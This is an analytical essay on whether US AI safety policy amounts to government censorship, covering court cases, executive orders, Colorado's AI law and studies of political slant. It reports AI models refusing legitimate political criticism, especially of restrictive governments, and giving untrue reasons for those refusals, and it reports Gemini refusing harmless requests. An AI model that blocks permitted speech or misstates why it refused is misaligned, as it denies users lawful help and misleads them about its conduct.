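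The other danger is that officials will make AI models withhold speech. A chatbot that declines a request prevents a text from being written, rather than removing one already posted. Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, and describes himself as left-wing, raised this fear at the same hearing (Lukianoff 2024, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*). He warned that a regulatory panic could let a few people decide for everyone else which ideas "and even questions" to permit, in the name of "safety" or "alignment". He also expected heavy regulation to leave a handful of companies in control of the technology. If those companies shared the same political bias, the public would have nowhere else to get a different view.

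The December report applied this fear to the administration's AI policy. *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman, 2026) quotes the report's central passage, in which the staff accuse officials of pressing companies to "advance equity", stop "algorithmic discrimination" and reduce "harmful and biased outputs". The staff wrote that companies "raced to comply" and even let the government inspect new models before release.

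The government's AI safety institutes come into the story only here. They tested models and wrote guidance, and they did not moderate anyone's posts. A grant for a misinformation detector may be a bad use of public money, but it is not evidence about them. The case against AI safety work therefore depends on the claim that officials made models withhold speech, and that claim has four premises:

1. Federal officials have pressed technology companies to suppress lawful speech before.
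2. "Misinformation" and "harmful bias" have no fixed meaning, so an official can stretch them to cover opinions that he or she dislikes.
3. A "voluntary" framework is not really voluntary if the agencies behind it can punish a company for ignoring it.
4. What an AI model writes is expression that the First Amendment protects.

If all four hold, an official who urges a company to make its model "safer" may be suppressing speech without any law having passed.

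### Did officials press the platforms?

Hardly anyone disputes that the White House pressured the companies, but there is disagreement about whether the pressure changed anything. In May 2024, staff of the House Judiciary Committee reported that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies by the end of 2021 in ways "directly responsive" to White House criticism. At the February hearing, Jordan read out an internal Amazon email in which an employee wondered whether the administration wanted the company to remove books or cared more about search results.

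The Supreme Court majority in *Murthy v. Missouri* asked for more than this. It wanted lower courts to look for a link between a particular official and a particular restriction, and to weigh that link against the platform's "independent incentives to moderate content", in a passage quoted in Communications Daily's *SCOTUS Rejects White House Social Media Injunction for Lack of Standing* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Rejects Conspiracy Theory Behind Murthy v Missouri* highlights the majority's criticism that the appeals court had treated the officials, the platforms and the plaintiffs "each as a unified whole". The House staff's evidence has the same weakness. A company that tightened its rules after White House criticism may have given in to pressure, but it may also have been responding to advertisers' concerns and the pandemic.

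Critics reply that the US Supreme Court set a standard almost nobody can meet. *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (Sperry, 2024) concluded that "challenging backdoor censorship just got a lot harder". Pressure by private email leaves few traces, and the person whose post disappears will struggle to find them. The three dissenting justices, Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have let the case continue.

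The reply is a good one about the platforms, since a failure to trace the pressure does not show that it was harmless. It gives less support to the argument about AI, because the officials who emailed Facebook about vaccines worked in the White House and the health agencies, while those who test AI models work for a standards agency. The earlier episode is a reason to look for pressure on AI companies, but the House staff still had to find it.

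### Words without a fixed meaning

The staff's complaint about vocabulary has better support. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has had a Defense Department contract. Lee Fang, an investigative journalist who testified alongside Lukianoff, said NewsGuard treated any report that Covid might have come from a laboratory as a conspiracy theory, and also went after left-leaning sites over their coverage of the war in Ukraine. Lukianoff objected to a disinformation index that listed the *New York Post* and the libertarian magazine *Reason* among the riskiest outlets in the country. If an official asks an AI company to reduce "misinformation", the effect depends on whose list of unreliable outlets the company uses.

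"Harmful bias" can stretch in the same way. It clearly covers a hiring model that marks women down, but a nervous developer might also apply it to a chatbot that writes a competent essay against affirmative action.

But a vague term can still have clear cases. FIRE, which campaigns against broad AI regulation, accepts that lawmakers may have legitimate reasons to address fraud, discrimination and election interference. An auditor does not need an opinion about party politics to check whether a lender's software turns down women more often than men with the same finances. Much AI safety work does not use disputed words such as "misinformation" at all. One example is testing whether a model can help someone break into a power station's computers.

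FIRE responds that officials have discretion in borderline cases, and that vague rules chill lawful speech because cautious companies avoid anything close to what is prohibited. The phrase "harmful or discriminatory outputs" in Biden's order invited this problem, since a company eager to please could interpret "harmful" to cover almost anything.

The premise still holds, then, for some of the government's language, and it also applies to Republican language. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy against companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the commission's premise speculative. An official could stretch "ideologically motivated distortions" just as far as "harmful bias", and anyone who objects to one phrase as vague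 ought to object to the other.

### When a request becomes a threat

A month before *Murthy*, the Supreme Court decided a case with much clearer facts. After a mass shooting, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, urged banks and insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association. Axios' *Supreme Court sides with NRA over First Amendment lawsuit* (2024) recounts the association's claim that she also threatened insurers with enforcement action if they kept it as a client. All nine justices agreed that such threats, if she made them, violated the First Amendment.

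Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission had pressured book distributors not to carry titles it found objectionable. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* states the principle she drew from that case, that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". Officials may still argue for their own views, so courts have to separate lawful attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce" in order to punish or suppress speech, as the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains.

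That distinction depends heavily on the official's power over the listener. Before the *Murthy* ruling, The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* noted that Vullo clearly had direct authority to punish insurance companies, but that the justices might not find that federal officials had the same authority over social media companies.

NIST has even less. It regulates nobody, and its AI Safety Institute could not fine a company or stop a release. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements covered research on the models' capabilities and risks and on ways of reducing those risks, and the institute planned to pass suggestions for safety improvements back to the companies. That November it published a joint test with its British counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.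 The testers looked at four things:

- biological capabilities
- cyber capabilities
- skill at software and AI development
- how well the model's safeguards held up against attempts to get round them

The House staff were right that companies let the government examine models before release, but none of the four subjects was political. The work on safeguards comes closest to the staff's worry, because a company that learns how easily users can get around its model's refusals will probably strengthen them. The British institute planned to test for biased outputs, but the First Amendment does not bind the British government.

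Critics have a stronger argument when they look at the Commerce Department as a whole, which includes NIST and also administers export controls. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed such controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company blocked access to them for all users in response. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the administration gave no public explanation. It argues that such powers can harm speech more than pressure over particular pieces of content.

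Cato also describes how a voluntary standard can become mandatory in practice without threats. An agency publishes a best practice, and the government starts to buy only from companies that follow it. Courts and insurers start treating it as evidence that a business is careful, and customers expect it too. By then, a company that ignores the standard is at a disadvantage, even though no official has told it to comply.

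AI companies do have reason to worry about displeasing the government, but under *Vullo* the government's power to punish them is not in itself a threat. Every large company depends on some agency for something, and if that alone made a request coercive, officials could hardly ask a business for anything. To show coercion, the House staff needed evidence like the insurers' account of an official who linked a penalty to a demand about speech. Their phrase "raced to comply" applies equally well to frightened and willing companies. A developer has its own reasons to let government specialists check whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

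The reporting duty in Biden's order was compulsory, but it did not restrict what a model could say.

### Whether a model's answers are speech

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment covers what a chatbot writes. FIRE points to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against the maker of a companion chatbot, as a sign that judges already have to decide. FIRE filed a brief in the case arguing that the First Amendment does cover chatbot output. Without that protection, it argues, officials would not need to pressure AI companies informally, because they could order the outputs they wanted.

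A chatbot's output is difficult to call speech because the chatbot has no opinions to express and nobody at the company has read what it just wrote for a user. But the people who make and use it do have opinions. Its developers choose how it should answer, and a user who asks for a protest leaflet and hands it out is expressing a view with its help. Readers also have an interest in what it writes. Printing presses likewise have no rights, but a law against printing criticism of the governor would still violate the Constitution.

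But this premise also works against the people who rely on it, because if a model's answers are its developer's expression, so are its refusals. Under *Halleck*, a private host may choose which speech to carry, which suggests that a company may build a chatbot that won't discuss politics, or even one with a political slant. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has sued Colorado, arguing that the state's AI law would silence speech that conflicts with the state's own views. In the Cato Institute's *Colorado's AI Law Hands Government Control Over Speech*, David Inserra warns that conservative states could pass similar laws that favor their own views. OpenAI or Anthropic could then make xAI's argument in court.

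The four premises together support the conclusion that officials may not threaten an AI company to make it change lawful answers. They do not show that testing a model for dangerous abilities is censorship, or that a company censors anyone when it decides on its own which requests its model should decline.

### Evidence from refusals

The argument would be stronger if models refused political requests more often for one side than the other. At the February hearing, Lukianoff gave an example that he called comical. His organisation asked ChatGPT to write a poem about why Jim Jordan was the best politician in the country, then repeated the request for every member of the committee. ChatGPT refused for Jordan and another Republican, Dan Bishop. It wrote what Lukianoff called generic poems for the Republicans Matt Gaetz and Harriet Hageman, and a poem for every Democrat.

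Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that her staff had asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the same kind of poem and got poems about Jordan and ten other Republicans, including Bishop. She entered them into the record and offered to read Jordan's aloud, but he declined. Lukianoff replied that he had screenshots. He agreed that the results varied from one attempt to the next, but said that the variation "consistently favors one side over the other".

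Neither test can settle the matter. The subcommittee had twelve Republicans and nine Democrats, so if ChatGPT had refused two members at random, both would have been Republicans about 31% of the time. If the two generic poems also count as failures, the chance that all four members would be Republicans falls to about 8%, which is only suggestive. Neither side told the hearing how often it had tried each name, and the two sides used slightly different wording. Even a proven slant would show only how OpenAI had trained its model, not that an official had asked for it.

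In July 2026 the Oversight Board published a much larger study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The Board is a body of outside experts that rules on Meta's content decisions, and its money comes from a trust that Meta funded. Its researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place they picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole.

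They then put seven requests to each model about each target. Two asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the government, and two asked for a justification of violence or a violent satire. The researchers made every request five times, for a total of 14,000 attempts, and got 13,524 usable responses. They sent everything in English from Australia, told the models to follow the user's wishes exactly, and switched off the hosting companies' extra content filters. A response counted as a refusal if the model declined or dodged the task, for instance by writing a flyer that contained no criticism. Software sorted the responses, and its results matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390.

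On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for criticism when the target was in a permissive place and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. The averages hide large differences between models, as the Board's figures for eight of the ten show:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
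| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

In a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. The estimate is rough because the study covered only ten places, and the confidence interval runs from under 3 to 27. Taiwan also fits the pattern poorly, since the Board classed it as permissive but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.

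Some kinds of request showed little or no gap. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places. They refused 94% of requests involving violence for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones.

The reasons that models gave for refusing were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to produce a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey on the grounds that it made no such material about "any political figure, regardless of country", but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, though the request came from Australia, where no such law applies. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behavior. They can still mislead a user who takes them for company policy.

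Models appealed to safety in some of their refusals and some of their opinions. Of the 232 responses in which models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 133 mentioned "risk", compared with 18 of 145 for permissive governments. A warning about arrest is sensible advice for someone in Riyadh, but it discourages someone planning a march in Brisbane from lawfully protesting against a foreign government.

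The Oversight Board thinks the pattern could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", but it could not determine the cause. Models may have learned caution from their training data, or companies may have trained them to be cautious, deliberately or by accident. Several AI companies did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked about the findings, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

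This evidence gives the House staff's argument mixed support. It confirms that refusals can suppress legitimate political speech and that companies do not explain them well. It does not show that American officials asked for any of the refusals, and the governments that benefited most were foreign autocracies. It also cannot show whether models favour Democrats, because Trump was the only American politician the researchers named. The gap is also not an unavoidable result of safety training, at least in this test. GPT-5.2 refused over 97% of the requests involving violence but still treated the two groups of places almost identically when the user only wanted criticism.

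### Three cases

**A refusal to give pathogen instructions.** Suppose a user asks how to make a virus spread more easily and the model declines. If the company made that choice itself, no constitutional question arises. If an official had threatened the company, the First Amendment would be relevant, since scientific information is speech, but the government would have an unusually strong justification. The complaint about vague words is weak here, because working instructions for making a virus more contagious are dangerous whatever the reader's politics.

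The critics' own proposals allow this kind of safety work. Cato wants Congress to bar AI standards from suppressing content beyond "limited, enumerated catastrophic harms". The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand what the most advanced models can do. The House argument applies only if the refusals spread to other questions. A model that declines every question about viruses would also refuse to help a biology student, or a voter who wants to know whether Covid came from a laboratory.

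Labelling a faked video doesn't remove it, so "censorship" is an odd word for the practice. Much depends on the label's wording. An expert can often check a factual claim such as "Made with AI", but "Misleading" is a judgement of the kind that made fact-checkers so unpopular with conservatives.

A platform that chooses to label content is exercising its own speech, but a state that orders the label is compelling speech. FIRE counts compelled disclosures among its serious First Amendment concerns about AI laws. California went further and restricted "materially deceptive" election content. According to FIRE, a federal court warned in response that fear of digital fakery does not let legislators "bulldoze over" the tradition of critique, parody and satire. Such a restriction could cover even an obvious joke about a candidate, because it may deceive someone. The House argument is therefore much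 stronger against some labelling laws than against a platform's own labels, where it is very weak.

The White House also supports some rules about fakes. It praises the Take It Down Act, a law against deepfake abuse, and suggests federal protection against unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting.

A model's refusal to praise a politician annoys people most, and the safety argument for it is the weakest of the three, since a flattering poem about a congressman harms nobody. A company might reasonably decide that its model should write no such poems, to stay out of politics. If the model writes them for one party only, users have a legitimate grievance.

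Even so, the grievance is against the company. This case best fits the popular idea of AI censorship, but it has the least evidence of government involvement. A First Amendment case would have to show that an official made a demand, that the company changed its training because of it, and that the change produced the refusal. Lukianoff's test shows, at most, the refusal. Biden's order provides little evidence for the rest, since it contained no request that companies treat Republicans less favorably.

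### Remedies proposed in 2026

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to stop federal officials from forcing AI companies and other technology firms to "ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological reasons. It also asked Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate the information the platform provides. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the framework creates no legal obligations and amounts to a list of requests to Congress.

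The framework's wording on coercion stays close to *Vullo*. It is also even-handed, since "compel" would cover an official who forces a company to add conservative opinions as well as one who forces it to remove them. But in the same framework, the White House wants AI services that are likely to attract minors to check users' ages, and NetChoice, a technology industry group, cautions that such identity checks can keep people from lawful speech.

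Hageman introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act on 11 June 2026. By her office's account, it would let any American citizen whom a federal employee injures through certain conduct sue that employee in federal court. The employee must have tried to "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI provider to do one of four things:

- suppress, remove or alter outputs because of viewpoint, ideology or religious belief
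- change training data, model weights or settings in order to filter or distort expression by viewpoint
- deny someone access, or give them a worse service, because of their views or party
- collect or disclose information about a user's prompts in order to monitor or penalise lawful expression

The last two verbs, "induce" and "encourage", go well beyond the Supreme Court's rule. *Vullo* lets officials persuade, but under this bill an official could be sued for persuasion alone. A counterterrorism officer who suggested that a company stop its chatbot from writing recruitment material for a jihadist group would be encouraging the company to suppress outputs, arguably because of their ideology. An official who urged a company to make its model less "woke" would run a similar risk, although Hageman's office cites Trump's order against "woke AI" in support of the bill.

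The bill also would not cover everything Hageman complains about. Her July article opens with the science grants for tools that police online posts. The four kinds of conduct all concern pressure on the companies that supply AI, so they would apparently not include an agency paying for such a tool or using one itself.

Plaintiffs would also still have to deal with *Murthy*. The Maryland State Bar Association's *Murthy v. Missouri A Case of Standing* notes that the plaintiffs in that case wanted protection against future suppression, so they had to show it was likely to happen again. A suit for damages over past suppression would avoid that problem, but plaintiffs would still have to trace the injury to a particular official. This could be harder with AI than with social media, where the deletion of a post can at least be dated, because a chatbot's refusal may come from millions of training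 examples that no single decision explains.

Disclosure by the government or by AI companies could help a plaintiff begin to show which official asked for what. A bipartisan discussion draft of a federal AI bill, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the Commerce Department study jawboning of AI companies. Cato considers a study too weak and would instead require officials to publish their communications with the companies, with protection for classified and private information. Within a week of the draft's release, Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act, which addresses the same problem. The Oversight Board wants disclosure from the companies, including a notice to the user whenever a government request or a legal restriction has shaped an answer.

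## Two meanings of bias: discrimination and political slant

When Biden's officials wrote about "harmful bias", they usually meant algorithmic discrimination, such as unjustified differences in how a system treats men and women. Trump's officials write about "ideological bias", meaning that a system's answers lean towards one political side. Federal AI policy dealt mostly with discrimination until January 2025 and has since dealt mostly with political slant. Some officials now treat work against discrimination as a cause of that slant.

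### A hiring tool that picks more men

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company, and software that ranks CVs selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a ratio of 0.67. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies published in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. To reach 0.8, the software would have to select 240 women.

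A low ratio does not prove algorithmic discrimination, because the difference may be due to chance or may be justified. An auditor first checks whether chance could explain it. If only ten men and ten women had applied and the software had picked three men and two women, the ratio would also be 0.67, but picking one more woman would close the gap. With 1,000 of each and the same selection rates, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times.

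The auditor then looks for the cause. Perhaps the software marks applicants down for gaps in their work history, and more of the women have gaps because they took time off to raise children. If past employees with gaps performed as well as the others, the company can drop the criterion and make the software fairer without making it less accurate. If the gaps do predict poor work, the company may be able to keep the criterion. US employment law allows a practice with unequal effects when it is related to the job and the business needs it, unless the employer has refused an equally good alternative that does less harm.

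New York City requires employers that use such software to have it independently audited every year and to publish the ratios, though it sets no pass mark. Applicants can also sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening tools claimed that the tools had an unlawfully unequal effect, and a federal court in California let the claim proceed.

This kind of audit involves little speech, since the auditor counts decisions about applicants. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), which defends both civil rights and free speech, makes the same distinction between speech and conduct. It argued in a comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that a developer's choices about what a chatbot may say are protected editorial decisions, while discrimination in hiring, housing or lending is conduct that governments may regulate.

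The distinction is a little less clear than the ACLU suggests. A company that sells screening software is selling information about people, and courts have upheld the Fair Credit Reporting Act, one of the ACLU's own examples of lawful regulation, as a limit on commercial speech. But governments have long regulated this sort of speech. The FTC used the act against RealPage, whose tenant-screening tool had wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records.

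### How researchers measure political slant

Researchers often measure political slant with paired prompts, two requests that differ only in their politics. Lukianoff used a crude version of this method when he requested poems about each member of a House subcommittee.

Suppose a tester writes 100 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt asks a model for a persuasive essay defending a left-wing position, and the other asks for an essay of the same length defending the opposing right-wing position. Graders compare the two essays for quality, depth and willingness to help. They find no real difference in 70 pairs, prefer the left-wing essay in 22 and prefer the right-wing essay in 8. The net slant is 22 minus 8, or 14 points to the left. If the model had no lean, the 30 uneven pairs should split roughly 15 to 15, and chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 8, in either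 direction, about 1.6% of the time.

Anthropic published a test of this kind, *Measuring political bias in Claude*, in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The main score was the share of pairs in which a model treated the two sides alike. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. All these models have since had successors. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was grading competitors with its own product, but it did not rank its own models first, and it published the method so that others could repeat the test.

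For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived this slant. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant.

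The two findings are compatible. A model may write equally good essays for both sides on request and still sound like a Democrat when asked an open question about gun control. Conservatives who say that chatbots lean left therefore have some evidence from answers to open questions, at least for the models of early 2025. That evidence does not show that the models refuse to help conservatives or that anyone intended the lean.

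A model that refuses both requests in every pair would look perfectly even-handed on a paired-prompt test, but it would be useless. The test also depends on the assumption that the two requests deserve equal treatment. That is reasonable for essays on tax rates, but not for essays on whether vaccines cause autism, because the evidence is heavily against a link.

### Google's Gemini images

In February 2024, users who asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of German soldiers of 1943 got some that showed Black or Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also produced Vikings, popes and American founders of the wrong race or sex. Within weeks of launching the image generator, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people.

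Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

The tuning had the sensible aim of reducing discrimination. Image models learn from pictures on the internet, and a model trained mostly on pictures of male doctors may draw a man whenever a user asks for a doctor. The request does not specify the doctor's sex, so a mixture of men and women is at least as accurate as only men. But the signers of the American Declaration of Independence were all men, and the same tuning produced false pictures of them, which gave critics their best example of political slant.

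The critics were right that fairness tuning can make a model's output false, and Google admitted the mistake. Some of them concluded more broadly that fairness and accuracy are opposed, but the case does not support this, because Google could have kept the variety in images of doctors while depicting popes accurately. The House staff's December 2024 report on AI censorship also cited the episode, but Raghavan's account describes an engineering error at Google and mentions no demand from an official.

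### From the Republican platform to the order on "woke AI"

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place the party wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and signed his own, *Executive Order 14179*, three days later. He called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" but did not define ideological bias.

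Meanwhile, federal officials were doing less to combat bias in the older sense of discrimination. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to stop enforcing, as far as the law allowed, rules against practices that have unequal effects without any intent to discriminate. The hiring example is one such practice. Congress had written the rule for employment into law, so a rejected applicant could still sue but could expect less help from the federal government. By then, NIST had also asked its research partners to work on reducing ideological bias.

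The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use. The framework lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as a characteristic of trustworthy systems, and mostly uses "bias" to mean discrimination. Its most explicit passage on DEI concerns who should work on AI risk inside an organisation. Companies could still calculate selection ratios if NIST deleted that passage, but they could tell from the recommended deletions which subjects the administration disfavoured.

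On the same day, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order on the AI that the government buys. At the signing, he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Trump's order cites three incidents, each showing a different fault, without naming the models. One is plainly Gemini's images, which depicted popes inaccurately. In another, a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. This was unequal treatment, which a paired prompt would catch, and a racial double standard of the kind that opponents of algorithmic discrimination object to. In the third, a model responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. This was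 an absurd moral judgement that no fact could have corrected.

The order tells agencies to buy only large language models whose developers follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its responses towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

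The exception in the second principle lets a company sell the government a model with a political slant if the company discloses that slant, for example by publishing the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

The definition of DEI causes more trouble. It covers the suppression of facts about race or sex and also "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so Trump nominally condemned both kinds of bias. But it also covers the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which an auditor may need when asking why a hiring tool prefers men. Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls Trump's view the inverse of Biden's, whose policy emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination. It asks what a ban on "dogmas such as DEI" could mean in practice other than requiring algorithms to discriminate.

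### What agencies now ask of vendors

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, turned the order into instructions in December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought, used milder language than Trump. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) keeps both principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second and omits the order's list of suspect concepts.

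Most of the guidance concerns paperwork. Before buying a language model, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- the policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more assurance may ask for the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its safety filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test. An agency may also ask about any change a company made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal government, such as Colorado or the European Union.

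If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract, and under Trump's order the vendor must then pay for the model's removal. The rules do not bind national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there when feasible. They also exempt models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

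Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidance does not ban any particular model. Agencies have begun to use the guidance, and the Department of Energy (2026) passed the two principles on to its contracting staff in May. Writing on the legal website Lawfare, Merve Hickok (2026) thinks the scrutiny is too weak because vendors may evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little attention. The objection is fair if the aim is to detect slant, because a company can choose the 200 prompts on which its model does best. But a stricter test would require a federal official to decide which answers are neutral, so people who worry about government control of speech should prefer the current documentation requirements.

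### Colorado's law and "false results"

The two meanings of bias came into conflict over a 2024 Colorado law. It required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In December 2025, Trump attacked the law by name in an executive order against state AI rules. He wrote that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups (quoted in Colorado Politics, *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*, 2025).

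This could conceivably happen. Suppose the hiring example is for a lorry driver's job, and the software selects everyone with the right licence, which 300 of the men and 200 of the women have. The ratio is again 0.67, but the software has made no mistakes. To select 250 men and 250 women, it would have to reject 50 licensed men and select 50 women who could not legally drive the lorry.

Colorado's law did not require that. It defined algorithmic discrimination as an unlawful difference in treatment or impact, but Trump omitted the word "unlawful" when he quoted the definition. Some requirements are lawful even if they affect groups differently. For example, an employer may insist that its drivers have licences. A company also could not simply raise the women's scores, because in 1991 Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

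In other cases a correction makes the results more accurate. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men applied for jobs more aggressively, even though this was no evidence that they were better qualified. Fixing such a fault gives employers better information.

Trump's claim is more plausible for cases between these two. Workers with long commutes may be more likely to quit, and in a segregated city the length of an applicant's commute may also depend on race. A company that deletes commute data to avoid a lawsuit gets a slightly worse forecast of who will quit. The worse forecast is not a lie, but the lost accuracy is a real drawback, and a nervous company may accept it even when the law would have let it keep the data.

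Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, defended the state's right to legislate while admitting that the law needed work. KUNC (2025), a Colorado radio station, reported his dismay that the administration was threatening to withhold federal money over the law. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law itself compelled companies to discriminate, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Three days later, a federal court temporarily barred Weiser from enforcing it.

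Colorado's legislators replaced the law in May, and the state House voted 57 to 6 for the new version. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives people notice and certain rights when companies use automated systems to make decisions about them. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its results. Companies can face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that enforcement was still on hold in October, when Weiser's office was preparing a hearing on the detailed rules.

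In its July 2026 proposal, the FTC said Colorado's revised law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one. The commission argues that AI companies advertise their products as aiming for accurate and useful answers, and that customers believe them. Under this argument, a company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal deceives those customers and breaks the federal law against deceptive business practices, while a company whose model makes honest errors does not. The FTC (2026) added that Colorado appears to "coerce" companies into altering outputs to serve the state's "ideological objectives", and that federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it.

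By this point the commission was treating the first meaning of bias as part of the second. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that a company could be at risk for training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses or for complying with a state law on employment discrimination. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, accuses the commission of falsely treating any attempt to correct discrimination as ideological bias that makes a system less accurate.

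The consumer law centre overstates the point by saying "any", because the commission's theory concerns *undisclosed* changes. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that a company may reduce its risk by telling users clearly and prominently what its system is for. This exception undermines the case against Colorado. A company that sells hiring software can test it for discrimination, as the state wants, and advertise this to employers, who would probably welcome it. The company would then be obeying both governments, and the commission would have to explain how their demands conflict. The ACLU adds that reasonable customers already expect a product to comply with civil rights law. No court has yet ruled on the commission's theory.

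Supporters of the administration see Colorado's law as different in kind from other AI rules. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants Congress to keep protections such as child safety and transparency but exclude "Colorado-style ideological mandates". This distinction is hard to apply to the hiring tool, because an audit that publishes two selection rates is both a transparency measure and the usual first step in finding discrimination.

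### Is a neutrality rule censorship?

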